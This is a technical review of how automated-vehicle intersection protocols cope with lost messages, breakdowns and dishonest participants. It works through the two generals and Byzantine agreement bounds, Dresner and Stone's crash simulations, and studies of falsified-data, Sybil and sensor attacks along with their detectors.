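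Suppose car A has the right to go first at a crossing and car B proposes that they swap. Both cars must adopt the new order or both must keep the old one, and if no message gets through, they must keep the old one. Suppose also that some protocol guarantees this, and that in one case ten messages arrive and both cars swap.

1. Replay the case, but lose the tenth message and anything sent after it. The sender of the tenth message has received exactly what it received before, so it still swaps.
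2. The protocol guarantees agreement, so the other car must swap too. Nine messages are therefore enough.
3. Lose the ninth message as well. Its sender cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, so it swaps, and again the other car must do the same.
4. Continue until no messages arrive. Both cars still swap, although with no messages they were supposed to keep the old order.

This is a contradiction, so no such protocol exists. Starting with a hundred messages would only add steps to the proof. *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (2021) gives a shorter version based only on the last message a general needs before attacking.

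Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the result by a lack of common knowledge. When B's proposal arrives, A knows about it. When A's reply arrives, B knows that A knows. Each further message that arrives adds one more level, but acting together requires all the levels at once, which is what they call common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals never reach it even if every messenger gets through, because a messenger could have been lost. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of knowledge that many practical systems can reach and that are sufficient for acting within a fixed time of each other.

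Repeating a message reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a channel loses 10 per cent of messages and each loss is independent, two attempts both fail 1 per cent of the time and three all fail 0.1 per cent of the time. At a crossing that handles 20,000 vital messages a day, about 20 a day would still not get through after three attempts each. With six attempts each, about one message would be lost every 50 days.

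Assuming that message losses are independent is optimistic. Savic and colleagues note that a large truck can block the channel for some time, so one loss makes the next more likely. In one of their cases, a loss is followed by another 90 per cent of the time. If the first attempt fails 10 per cent of the time, three attempts in a row fail 8.1 per cent of the time. Reducing the chance that every attempt fails to 0.1 per cent takes 45 attempts. At ten attempts a second, that takes about 4.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres.

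More attempts also take longer, and the traffic changes in the meantime. *AutoMCM* (2021), a system for negotiating manoeuvres between cars, repeats a message every tenth of a second until it reaches a time limit. In tests with two cars at 30 kilometres an hour, a one-second limit worked best when messages were lost. The paper cites measurements showing losses below 20 per cent where no buildings or trees block the signal, but many intersections have both.

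### Why granting is easier than revoking

The two cars cannot rule out a mismatch, but they can choose which kind to risk. If only B swaps, both cars try to go first and may collide, whereas if only A swaps, both wait. A should therefore give up its priority before it sends its agreement, and B should take priority only after that message arrives. A lost message then delays the cars but does not make them collide.

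Granting a reservation follows the same order. The manager reserves the tiles before it sends the Confirm, so a car that receives this one message can rely on the tiles being reserved for it. The manager doesn't need an acknowledgment from the car.

Revoking a reservation is harder because the car may enter until it receives a message telling it not to. Before the manager can give the tiles to another car, it has to know that the first car has received the revocation and will obey. The manager could safely keep the tiles reserved until the car sends an acknowledgement, but it cannot guarantee that one will ever arrive.

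Dresner and Stone concluded in the companion paper that reservations "cannot reliably be revoked" because the protocol has to tolerate lost messages and no self-interested car would acknowledge a revocation. These problems make each other worse, since a car that wants to keep its reservation can ignore the message, and the manager cannot tell whether the car ignored it or never received it.

When a design lets cars move by default, safety always depends on messages that revoke that permission. Savic and colleagues describe one such design by Colombo and Wymeersch, in which a supervisor at the crossing lets cars drive as they choose and overrides them when that would become unsafe. In simulations, accidents became much rarer, but a collision could still happen if the override message did not arrive.

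An expiry time removes part of the problem. A reservation in Dresner and Stone's protocol has a latest arrival time, after which a car that has not entered the intersection may not use it. The manager can then reuse the tiles without sending a message, as long as the clocks agree. Software engineers call this kind of permission a lease. A short lease limits how long the manager must honor a bad decision, but the car has to renew it more often, and each lost renewal makes the car stop unnecessarily.

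### Limiting disagreement

Message loss is often one-sided, so car A may receive B's message while B misses A's. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone, 2014) points out that cars may not know that others have missed something, and may then follow conflicting paths. Its protocol limits how long this disagreement can last rather than trying to eliminate it. All the cars switch to a fallback when messages are late or missing, and the time when only some have switched is limited to a constant on the order of milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 centimetres in ten milliseconds, which is small enough to allow for in a safety margin.

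Fixed deadlines make such a limit possible. Suppose every car must send a message each round, and B misses A's. B falls back and reports this in its next message. A either receives the report or notices that it is missing, and falls back either way. The two cars still switch at slightly different times, as the two generals result requires, so the fallback has to be safe while the other car is still following the original plan.

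*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) describes a stricter protocol. A car begins its manoeuvre only after every car on its list has answered and none has refused, so silence from a listed car is safe. If any car refuses, the requesting car sends a release to free the others and tries again later. A car that has given way may also move on once it finds that the other has left the contested area, even if the release never arrives. The list has to be right, however, because the requesting car does not wait for answers from cars missing from it.

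Savic and colleagues designed a protocol for two cars that tolerates an unknown but finite number of lost messages. Each car repeatedly broadcasts an ENTER message with its route and estimated time to the intersection, while braking hard enough to stop before the conflict area. It keeps braking until it has received the other car's ENTER message and then a routine "heartbeat" message, which shows that its own ENTER message got through. The car with the shorter estimated time then goes first, and the other slows down and waits for an EXIT message. If braking brings both cars to a stop, their identification numbers determine which goes first.

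Without losses, the cars settle the order in three rounds. One missed message raises this to five rounds, and three missed in a row raise it to seven, which take 0.7 seconds at ten rounds a second. Savic and colleagues conclude that the protocol is safe and live in all realistic situations. They assume that the cars have made contact beforehand, that transmitters work, and that the ENTER and EXIT messages eventually get through.

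In their worked examples, messages are lost at the start of the exchange. If one car instead misses only the final heartbeat, the other settles on an order while the first is still braking. This is still safe because the uncertain car brakes. Liveness is less clear, because if the braking car was supposed to go first, the other is waiting for its EXIT message while the braking changes the arrival times that decided the order.

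### When participants may lie

All of these proofs assume that cars are honest. If some cars may lie, agreement can be impossible even when every message arrives. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, without signed messages, agreement requires at least 3*t* + 1 participants when up to *t* of them may lie.

The smallest case has three cars, one of which may be lying. B announces to A and C whether it will go or yield, and A and C then compare what they received. If A and C are both honest, they must act on the same announcement. If B is honest, every other honest car must act on what B actually sent. Two situations show that no rule can meet both requirements:

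- B is honest and sends "yield" to both cars. C lies and reports to A that it received "go". Because B is honest, A must act on "yield".
- B lies, sending "yield" to A and "go" to C. C honestly reports to A that it received "go".

A receives the same two messages in both situations, "yield" from B and a report of "go" from C, so it must act on "yield" in both. In the second situation, C receives "go" from B and a report of "yield" from A. As far as C can tell, A is the liar, so C must act on "go". A and C, the two honest cars, therefore act on different announcements. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because a liar can repeat the same lies in every later round.

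A fourth car, D, resolves this. A, C and D each collect three versions of B's announcement, one directly from B and two from the other cars, and act on the majority. If B is honest, at most one version is false. If B is the liar, the other three cars report honestly and collect the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

The general bound follows from the three-car case. If six participants could tolerate two liars, three cars could each simulate two of the six. One lying car would then count as two liars, so the three cars could reach agreement despite a liar, which the three-car case rules out. Two liars therefore require at least seven participants, and three require at least ten.

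Many conflicts at a crossing involve only two cars, so if one is dishonest, there is no honest majority. With a manager, the cars don't need to agree among themselves, but they all depend on the manager being honest. Experiments are needed to show how actual attacks exploit these weaknesses.

### What proofs cannot show

A proof applies to a model, and the model may leave out an important fault. Zhang and Cassandras derive timetables that guarantee collision avoidance. Their listed assumptions cover overtaking, sensors, turns and the cars' starting conditions, but not lost messages. In the model of Alpturer and colleagues, a car whose radio has failed still drives normally. If its engine failed instead, the cars behind it would never cross, which would break the guarantee that every car eventually crosses (liveness).

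A liveness proof without a time limit holds whether the wait is three seconds or an hour, so delays under realistic message loss have to be measured.

A proof also cannot establish how often its assumptions hold. Savic and colleagues suggest a tolerance of one in a billion for misjudging whether a car is about to enter the capture area. That figure is reliable only if the positioning system's error estimates are accurate, and they may be wrong in a tunnel or between tall buildings. Assumptions can also fail for many cars at once. On an icy evening, every car approaching an intersection may need far more than 19 metres to stop. Engineers call this correlated failure, because the failures share a cause. Multiplying the small failure rates of individual cars would then badly understate the risk.

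## Experiments with lost messages, delays and broken-down vehicles

The safety argument for reservations assumes that a car with permission to cross keeps to its timetable, but a car with a burst tyre cannot. In their main 2008 paper, Dresner and Stone simulated such a breakdown by stopping one vehicle inside a busy intersection and counting the vehicles that crashed in the next 60 seconds.

### One stopped car in a busy crossing

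The simulated crossings had between three and six lanes in each direction, and the paper gives results for three and six. Traffic was near the system's capacity, at five vehicles a second with three lanes and ten with six. To start an incident, the program chose a random point inside the crossing and drew a north–south line and an east–west line through it. The first vehicle to reach either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any vehicle that touched a stopped vehicle also stopped permanently.

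Dresner and Stone compared three versions of the intersection manager. One kept granting reservations after the crash. Another refused all new requests but sent no warning. The full version refused new requests and also broadcast an Emergency-Stop message, which only a set share of the vehicles could receive. The table shows the average number of crashed vehicles, including the one the program stopped.

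| Manager's reaction | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Refuses new requests | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also warns; 20% receive it | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| Also warns; 40% receive it | 2.28 | 2.90 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| Also warns; 60% receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
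| Also warns; 80% receive it | 1.71 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| Also warns; all receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

When the manager did not react, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the crossing and stuck out into the approach lanes. With three lanes, the count levelled off after about 50 seconds. With six, vehicles were still colliding when the minute ended, so a longer run would have raised the count above 90.9.

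The driver agents ignored vehicles that their sensors detected inside the crossing, so the cars did not brake. The manager packs traffic so tightly that normal operation looks dangerous. In the earlier example with four tiles, car B is only 1.25 metres short of the northeast tile when car A leaves it. On an open road, a car would brake if it detected another that close across its path. If B braked here, it would miss its reserved time and might block a third car. The driver agent therefore relies on the manager's plan, which works well until a crash makes it wrong.

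Refusing new requests accounted for most of the improvement. A car without a reservation stops at the line by default, so the manager can close the crossing even if none of its messages arrive. The first cars stopped short of the crossing about three seconds after the incident, and no collisions occurred more than 15 seconds after it. With six lanes, the average fell from 90.9 to 3.23.

The manager sends the Emergency-Stop message to cars that already have reservations. It cannot reliably cancel these reservations, so it asks the cars not to use them even though they are still valid. A car that can still stop before the line does so. A car already inside the intersection starts reacting to its sensors again and brakes if it detects an imminent collision. When every vehicle received the message, the six-lane average fell to 1.77, and in 60 per cent of incidents no other vehicle crashed. When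 only 20 per cent received it, the average was 3.15, which was too close to 3.23 to show a difference in this experiment.

Dresner and Stone first planned to have every car that received the message brake to a halt. They decided this would be more dangerous, because cars that would otherwise have driven clear would stop in the intersection and become extra obstacles. The harm would be greatest when the wreck is at the edge of the intersection, where few cars would have hit it. The argument is convincing, but they give no crash counts for this version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

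The number of vehicles that crash doesn't show how severe the crashes were, so Dresner and Stone also added up the squares of the speeds at which vehicles crashed, as a rough measure of damage. With six lanes and only automated vehicles, refusing new requests cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the Emergency-Stop message halved what remained.

The runs with 5 per cent human drivers had smaller pile-ups. Dresner and Stone attribute this to the wider gaps that the manager leaves for people, and to simulated human drivers who did not enter blindly. But these runs also had only a third of the traffic, which would have reduced the pile-ups by itself, so the figures cannot show that a few human drivers make a crossing safer.

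### Late detection

A manager can only react to a crash that it has detected. In the main runs, the crashed car reported itself at once, as if by a device like an airbag trigger. Dresner and Stone also considered detecting crashes with cameras at the crossing, which would probably be slower, or by the lack of a Done message, which the manager can't notice until the car should have left.

To test slower detection, Dresner and Stone delayed the manager's reaction by one, three and five seconds. With a five-second delay, about as many vehicles crashed as when the manager reacted at once but no vehicle received its warning. They concluded that each second of a short delay does about as much harm as 20 per cent of vehicles missing the message, and that the two effects add together. For the six-lane crossing, that is about 0.3 extra crashed vehicles per second of delay.

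The rule holds only on average. In the six-lane crossing, reducing the share of vehicles that receive the message from 100 to 80 per cent adds 0.53 crashed vehicles, while reducing it from 20 per cent to zero adds 0.08. Fixing the last few vehicles without a working receiver therefore helps most. The rule also fails for long delays, when most of the damage happens before the manager reacts.

### Whether rarer crashes would offset larger ones

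Dresner and Stone claimed that their system would be safer overall if it made incidents 70 per cent rarer. They used the six-lane case in which no vehicle receives the warning, and assumed that an accident today involves only one vehicle. Each incident would then involve 3.23 times as many vehicles, so the total number of crashed vehicles stays the same if

required fall in incidents = 1 − (1 ÷ 3.23) = 69 per cent

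The arithmetic is right and the one-vehicle assumption is cautious. If today's accidents involved two vehicles on average, a fall of 38 per cent would be enough. The answer depends much more on how the manager reacts:

| Six lanes, all automated | Vehicles per incident | Required fall in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles receive the warning | 1.77 | 44% |
| No vehicle receives it | 3.23 | 69% |
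| No vehicle receives it, and detection takes 5 seconds | about 4.7 | about 79% |
| Manager does not react | 90.9 | 99% |

The figure of 4.7 comes from adding the two effects, as Dresner and Stone's rule suggests.

To show that such a fall was achievable, they cited a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration that attributed over 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. If automation prevented all of these, the remaining 5 per cent, at 3.23 vehicles each, would wreck about 16 per cent as many vehicles as today, which matches their prediction of over 80 per cent fewer collisions. With a manager that did not react, the same 5 per cent would wreck about 4.5 times as many vehicles as today.

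The 5 per cent figure is the weakest part of the argument. It counts vehicle and road faults that caused accidents among human drivers, who leave wide gaps and watch the road. When a car stalls at an ordinary junction, other drivers usually steer around it and nobody records an accident. In a tightly packed reservation crossing, the same stall could cause a collision. Dresner and Stone note that today's generous margins make traffic less sensitive to small and moderate faults. If such faults caused incidents about six times as often as they now cause accidents, the benefit would disappear. Testing the claim properly would require data on how often vehicles break down in crossings, including breakdowns that currently do no harm.

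### Lost messages

In the breakdown experiment, the only messages that went missing were warnings. Savic and colleagues calculated how much delay the loss of ordinary messages causes in their two-car protocol. If one car misses *f* messages in a row and the other misses none, the number of rounds needed for agreement is

rounds = 3 + 2 × (*f* ÷ 2, rounded up)

They combined this formula with published radio measurements from General Motors cars on open roads and on roads with obstacles such as tunnels and bridges. At a distance of 300 metres, their fitted curves give a delivery rate of 83 per cent on open roads and 68 per cent among obstacles. If losses are independent, the 68 per cent rate leads to an average of about 3.7 rounds. At ten rounds a second, that takes 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds when nothing is lost.

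Agreement takes longer when message losses come in runs. If each loss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the paper's formula gives an average of about 1.1 seconds at the same distance. This is too high because the formula gives long runs too much weight. If each run instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each round, the average is about 0.64 seconds. Both figures are small next to the roughly three seconds a car takes to cross, which supports the paper's conclusion that failures increase the delay only slightly. However, they cover only the time to reach agreement, not the time a car needs to regain the speed it lost by braking.

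In a follow-up, *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication*, Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017) based each car's driving on its own sensors. When messages are available, they override the sensors to save time. If the messages stop, the car can still detect what is in front of it, unlike the driver agents that drove into the wreckage in the 2008 simulation.

Lost updates can also cause collisions when cars do not wait by default. In the simulations of *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing*, a manager steers all the cars and recalculates their paths every tenth of a second. When there are too few radio channels for every car to report its position, the manager predicts the missing positions and carries on. With 20 cars and 20 channels, the probability of a collision was 5.0 per cent per simulated crossing. With 5 channels,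 it rose to 9.4 per cent, while the time for all the cars to cross rose only from 18.9 to 20.9 seconds. With an older method that the paper used for comparison, the probability of a collision rose from 7.0 to 13.8 per cent.

Random packet loss had less effect. With ten channels, losing 10 per cent of reports raised the collision probability from 6.8 to 7.4 per cent. (The text gives these figures in reverse, which contradicts its statement that losses increase collisions.) Over 500 simulated crossings, that is 37 collisions instead of 34, a difference that could easily be chance. A lost report probably does little harm if another follows a tenth of a second later, whereas a car without a channel may go longer without reporting.

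All these collision rates would be unacceptable on a road. They partly reflect the settings, which combined dense traffic and noisy position data with a planner that accepted up to a 10 per cent risk of collision. In a separate test with 20 cars and enough channels, tighter limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent produced 4, 2 and 3 collisions in 500 runs. The paper attributes the increase from 2 to 3 to limits so strict that the planner has too little room to find a safe path. But a difference of one collision is too small to support any explanation. Even 500 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 170.

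*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) deals with platoons, which are lines of vehicles that follow each other closely. It models random message losses separately from losses that come in fixed runs. When a message is missing, the following vehicle keeps applying the last acceleration value it received. If the vehicle in front brakes during a long run of losses, the two may collide.

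Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second and can brake equally hard. If the following car learns one second late that the car in front is braking, it travels an extra 15 metres before it stops. The cars will collide if the gap between them is less than 15 metres, unless the following car's own sensors detect the braking.

### The distance that a delay costs

A car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the command to brake arrives 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 3 metres first, so it needs 25.5 metres in total.

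A car that waits for permission can allow for this delay by sending its request earlier. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, it must send the request at least 25.5 metres from the line. If the answer arrives later than expected, the car brakes and loses time. But if a car stops only when it receives a message, the same unexpected delay uses up the gap between it and the other traffic.

Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, calculated how much extra space a controller needs if it knows the latency. In their model, a roadside computer sends each car a target speed at regular intervals. The car's actual speed may differ from the target by a limited amount, and messages take the same time in each direction. The computer knows which speeds it has commanded, so it can predict how far a car has moved since its last report. Only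 the possible speed error makes the prediction uncertain:

range of possible positions = 2 × speed error × (latency + time step)

With a speed error of 0.5 metres per second, a latency of 0.2 seconds and a time step of one second, the car could be anywhere within a 1.2-metre range. Latency accounts for only 0.2 metres of this, far less than the 3 metres the car travels during the delay.

The computer assumes the worst case, with the following car as far forward as it could be and the car ahead as far back. Liu and colleagues proved that it can find a safe command for the next step if and only if the following car could still keep its minimum distance by braking as hard as it can. They also derived conditions under which this remains true at every later step.

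The extra space reduces the number of cars that can cross. In the worst case for traffic flow, cars from the two roads alternate, and the guaranteed capacity is

vehicles per second = speed ÷ (range of possible positions + minimum time gap × speed)

With the same speed of 15 metres a second and minimum gap of 1.5 seconds, capacity is about 2,280 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,300 without latency. The loss is small because the computer can predict most of the movement. Liu and colleagues did not test this theoretical result in a simulation. The result assumes that latency is constant, known and much shorter than the time step, and that every message arrives.

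Language models take much longer to answer, so Lakas and colleagues sent queries early and reused stored decisions. The stored decisions covered up to 98.8 per cent of cases in medium traffic, and the system never had to fall back due to a late or missing answer. The simulations therefore did not test what happens when an answer is missing.

### Tests on scale models and full-size vehicles

*Crossroads* (Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava, 2017) measured these delays on one-tenth-scale cars with a top speed of 3 metres a second. Each car requested a speed from a manager when it was 3 metres from the crossing. In the simplest version, the car changed to the new speed as soon as the answer arrived. The manager could not predict exactly when that would happen, so it could not predict the car's exact position.

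To measure the cars' errors, the researchers had a car accelerate from 0.1 to 3 metres a second, and brake from 3 to 0.1, over 20 trials. Control errors came to at most 75 millimetres, and differences between clocks added 3 millimetres. Communication and computation delays added more. When four cars arrived together, the manager needed up to 135 milliseconds to calculate its answers, and the radio added 15 milliseconds. At top speed, a car covers 45 centimetres in those 150 milliseconds. With these margins added in front and behind, a car 57 centimetres long takes up about 1.6 metres of road.

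Andert and colleagues removed the 45-centimetre margin by adding to the manager's answer a time at which the car must act on it. They set this time to the moment of the request plus the longest possible round trip. Until then the car keeps its old speed, so the manager can predict where it will be when the change begins. If no answer arrives in time, the car slows down, prepares to stop and sends another request.

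They ran each of ten traffic patterns ten times. Average waits were 1.08 to 1.24 times as long in the older version as with timed commands, and the difference was largest when all the cars arrived almost together. In simulations with 160 cars, timed commands also did better than Dresner and Stone's reservation system, but the size of the gain is unclear because the abstract gives an average improvement of 1.36 times and the results section gives 1.15. Both figures are for throughput, calculated as the number of cars divided by their total waiting time rather than as the number of cars that cross per hour.

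Dresner and Stone's protocol avoids the same error by having the car propose its own arrival time, so a late reply does not change the plan. But according to Andert and colleagues, it requires up to 20 times as much computation and message traffic, because a car has to keep sending requests after a refusal.

Khayatian later developed the timed method into Crossroads+, which reduced position uncertainty by 15 per cent compared with conventional methods and improved throughput by up to 36 per cent. But timing does not fix every error. Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava point out in *RIM* that a manager that calculates speeds from a model of the car is vulnerable to inaccuracies in the model and to outside disturbances.

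Tests with slow model cars can hide timing problems. Andert and colleagues criticised an earlier test by Fok and others for this. It used four model cars at 0.5 metres a second, and at that speed a car moves only 7.5 centimetres during a 150-millisecond delay. The same concern applies to some recent tests. The cars in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* also had a top speed of 0.5 metres a second. Those in the demonstration by Farina and colleagues reached 1 metre a second and had a negotiation zone 2 metres long, so each had at least two seconds to reach an agreement.

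However, these tests encountered faults that nobody had programmed. In the miniature testbed, the roadside sensors detected a human-driven car that was not there and failed to detect an automated one. The software discarded the false detection by checking it against the human-driven car's previous position. Missing the automated car did no harm because its own messages gave its position. In Farina and colleagues' demonstration, negotiation rarely failed, and the usual cause was a flat battery. Their fallback of stopping every car is safe for four model cars at walking pace, but Dresner and Stone rejected a similar response for a crowded crossing.

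Full-size tests have covered fewer interactions. Savic and colleagues describe an experiment by Hafner and others (2013) in which a system took control from the driver when a car was about to enter an area where a collision would be unavoidable. The system prevented every collision in the tests, but it was designed only for communication delays up to the maximum the researchers had measured.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a roadside controller on a campus in Tokyo. The controller took about 42 milliseconds to make a decision, during which a car at 15 metres a second would travel 0.63 metres. The test car stopped 8.5 metres from pedestrians. The researchers left tests with several automated vehicles to future work, so the trial provides little evidence about how such vehicles would share an intersection when messages fail.

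The fallback is also unfinished in some systems that use real vehicles. *A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that sends traffic-light information to electric cars. The system still needed a way to keep operating after a lost connection without relying on a human or coming to a full stop.

### Faults that the simulations leave out

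Dresner and Stone's simulation does not model the physics of a crash, so vehicles that collide stop instantly. A real vehicle might skid into another lane or push the car it hits out of the way. Skidding would block more of the intersection, but a car that slows gradually gives those behind it more time to react. It is therefore hard to say whether the figure of 3.23 is too high or too low.

Each run also begins with a single broken vehicle, which leaves out correlated failures such as a software error in every car of the same model. The program also simplifies message loss by deciding in advance which vehicles cannot receive the warning. On a real road, a large truck could block the signal to a whole queue of cars at once. The manager keeps working in every run, and no vehicle deliberately breaks down where it would cause the most damage.

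The experiment also ends before the intersection reopens. Dresner and Stone prioritized preventing further collisions over restoring normal traffic, and left the best way to restore it for later research. Every car without a reservation has to wait until the manager starts granting reservations again. Somebody must remove the wrecks and confirm that the tiles are clear, and the protocol has no message for either task.

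## Studies of lying, faulty and invented participants

No vehicle in the breakdown experiment was trying to cause harm. The reservation protocol makes a similar assumption. Dresner and Stone reasoned in 2008 that cars have no incentive to misstate their arrival time or speed. The manager's Confirm message binds a car to a time and speed, so a car that is only trying to cross could be left with a reservation it cannot use if it misstated them.

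Others might gain from a lie. A taxi company could profit if its cars always went first. An extortionist could threaten to block a city centre at rush hour, and someone who wanted to hurt people could try to cause a crash. The false information can come from a vehicle, the radio channel or the manager. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Source | Collision | Congestion | Private advantage |
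|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Reports a false position | Invents cars that never cross | Misstates its preferred time |
| Channel | Alters positions on their way to the manager | Blocks requests | Blocks a competitor's requests |
| Manager | Promises one tile to two cars | Refuses every request | Serves one company's cars first |

Most of the studies below deal with vehicles or the channel and assume that the manager is honest.

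### Cars that misreport their times

*Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) uses game theory to study two self-interested cars. Each car has a preferred time to cross and dislikes being early as much as being late. The car that reports the earlier time goes first, and both must cross exactly when the intersection manager tells them to.

Suppose crossing takes four seconds, car A wants to cross in 10 seconds, and car B wants to cross in 11. If both are honest, A crosses at 10 seconds and B at 14, three seconds later than it wants. If B reports 9 instead, it crosses two seconds early rather than three seconds late, and A has to wait until 13. But A can expect this and report an earlier time too. If both cars can reach the intersection within 8 seconds, the analysis predicts that A will report a time between 8 and 9 seconds and B will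 report a slightly later time. Neither car can then gain by changing its report. A still goes first, but both reports are false and A crosses up to two seconds earlier than it wants.

A car may even report an earlier time than it can meet if it expects the other car to undercut it. If the other car doesn't, the first car is left with a slot it cannot use.

Sayin and colleagues propose a mechanism that collects the cars' true times and chooses their reports for them, so that a car gains nothing by lying. In the example, the fairest result is for A to cross at 8.5 seconds and B at 12.5, each 1.5 seconds from its preferred time. The analysis covers only two cars with identical preferences, but it shows that the 2008 assumption can fail without any malice, although these lies cause delay and discomfort rather than danger.

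### What a signature proves

In several of these protocols, each car signs its messages with its own secret key, and an authority issues a certificate that links the key to a registered vehicle. The receiver can then check that the holder of that key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since.

Neither check shows that the message is true. B can sign a false position, and an intruder who has taken over B's computer can sign with B's own key. Kang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *NWADE*, note that authentication may help identify a compromised vehicle after an accident but cannot stop it causing one. Reputation systems have a similar weakness, because an attacker can take over a car that already has a good reputation.

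Signatures still help to settle disputes afterwards. *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2011) describes a case in which a roadside unit, a radio station beside the road, alters a car's message and then blames the car. The car can use its signature to prove what it sent, and the authority can revoke the unit's certificate.

False data can make connected traffic lights cause congestion even when the data is properly signed. In 2018, Chen and others demonstrated a congestion attack on I-SIG, a system that plans green times from data that approaching cars send. According to *A Blockchain-Based Architecture for Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2019), false data about a single vehicle was enough to cause congestion, and the controller could not validate its data within the 5 to 7 seconds it had for planning. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic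 Environments* (2021) adds that the attack was possible even assuming I-SIG used a credential system.

Keeping the control program secret may not help much. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who has no access to I-SIG's control logic and instead builds a substitute model of it to choose the false data.

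Checking messages also takes time, which an attacker can exploit. In a thesis at York University in Toronto, Khalajiolyaie (2025) used queueing theory to model how malicious messages affect a connected car's processing of detection and control signals. If a flood of messages delays a valid reply, it affects the car in the same way as a slow radio link.

### False data on the way to its destination

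An attacker may be able to alter data without controlling any vehicle. In *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016) studied a supervisor that receives cars' positions and rules out speeds that would lead to a collision. In their example, two cars on different roads start at position 1, can drive at speed 1 or 3, and could collide between positions 9.5 and 12.5.

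After one step, the cars are at positions 2 and 4, but the attacker changes the second car's reported position to 5. Given the true positions, the supervisor would make the first car drive slowly and the second fast. The false position leads it to also allow both to drive slowly, which would make a collision unavoidable. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos call this a deadlock because no safe command is left. The cars in their model cannot stop, so the supervisor has no safe default.

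They added a detector that predicts where each car could be and adds up how far the reported positions fall outside that range, minus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The false position in the example causes no alarm, because ordinary disturbances could have moved the car that far. A lower threshold catches smaller lies but produces more false alarms when measurements are noisy.

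The proposed solution is a supervisor that considers every position the car could be in, given its past commands and measurements, and allows only speeds that are safe for all of them. This requires a limit on how long an attack can last. The higher the limit, the more positions the supervisor must consider and the less freedom the cars have. In the example, if an attack can last four steps or more, the supervisor fixes the order at the start and allows no later change.

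The method also assumes that each car's first reported position is true. Otherwise, an attacker could add "zombie" cars that do not exist or make real ones invisible, and Ghafouri and Koutsoukos acknowledge that their problem would no longer be well defined. After an alarm, human drivers or a fail-safe controller must take over. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos do not design that controller, so what to do without a human remains an open question.

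*Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) focuses on detecting such attacks quickly. In its simulation, two cars approach an intersection at 8 and 10 metres a second. The second car follows the first as if both were on the same road. It uses measurements of their relative distance and speed, and the first car's acceleration command, which it receives by radio. Half a second into the run, an attacker starts to falsify that command. The gap between the cars gradually shrinks, and they crash in the intersection at 4.8 seconds.

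The detector compares the measured motion with the motion that the received command should produce. It detected the attack briefly at 0.64 seconds and consistently from 0.82 seconds, about four seconds before the crash. An older method detected it only at 2.73 seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop, so the older method would have left almost no time to spare.

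Keijzer and colleagues proved that the detector never raises a false alarm as long as sensor noise and modelling errors stay within known limits. It is certain to catch an attack only if the attack is large enough and lasts long enough. The detector also relies on measurements that have not been falsified, and the second car needs side-facing sensors or help from roadside equipment to make them. The simulation does not cover what the car should do after an alarm.

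### Invented vehicles and trust scores

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) studies such attacks at a crossing that works much like Zhang and Cassandras's, where a coordinator numbers the cars in order of arrival.

Each car keeps its distance only from the car immediately ahead in its lane and from the car that goes immediately before it at each point where paths cross. This is normally enough, because that car also keeps its distance from the one before it, but an invented car doesn't have to. Suppose car 1 (real), car 3 (invented) and car 4 (real) follow each other in the same lane. Car 4 keeps a safe distance from the position the attacker reports for car 3. If the attacker moves that position forward past car 1, car 4 closes the gap and runs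 into car 1. The simulations showed that an invented car could cause real cars to collide this way, both from behind and where their paths crossed.

To prevent this, the coordinator gives each car a trust score between 0 and 1, based on four checks:

1. Do the cars that should be able to see this car report seeing it?
2. Is its reported starting position consistent?
3. Does it move in a physically possible way?
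4. Does it keep the required distances and stay within its speed and acceleration limits?

Passing a check adds to the car's good evidence, and failing one adds to its bad evidence. Evidence that involves other cars counts for less if those cars have low trust, and all evidence fades with time. The score is

trust = good evidence ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence + a constant)

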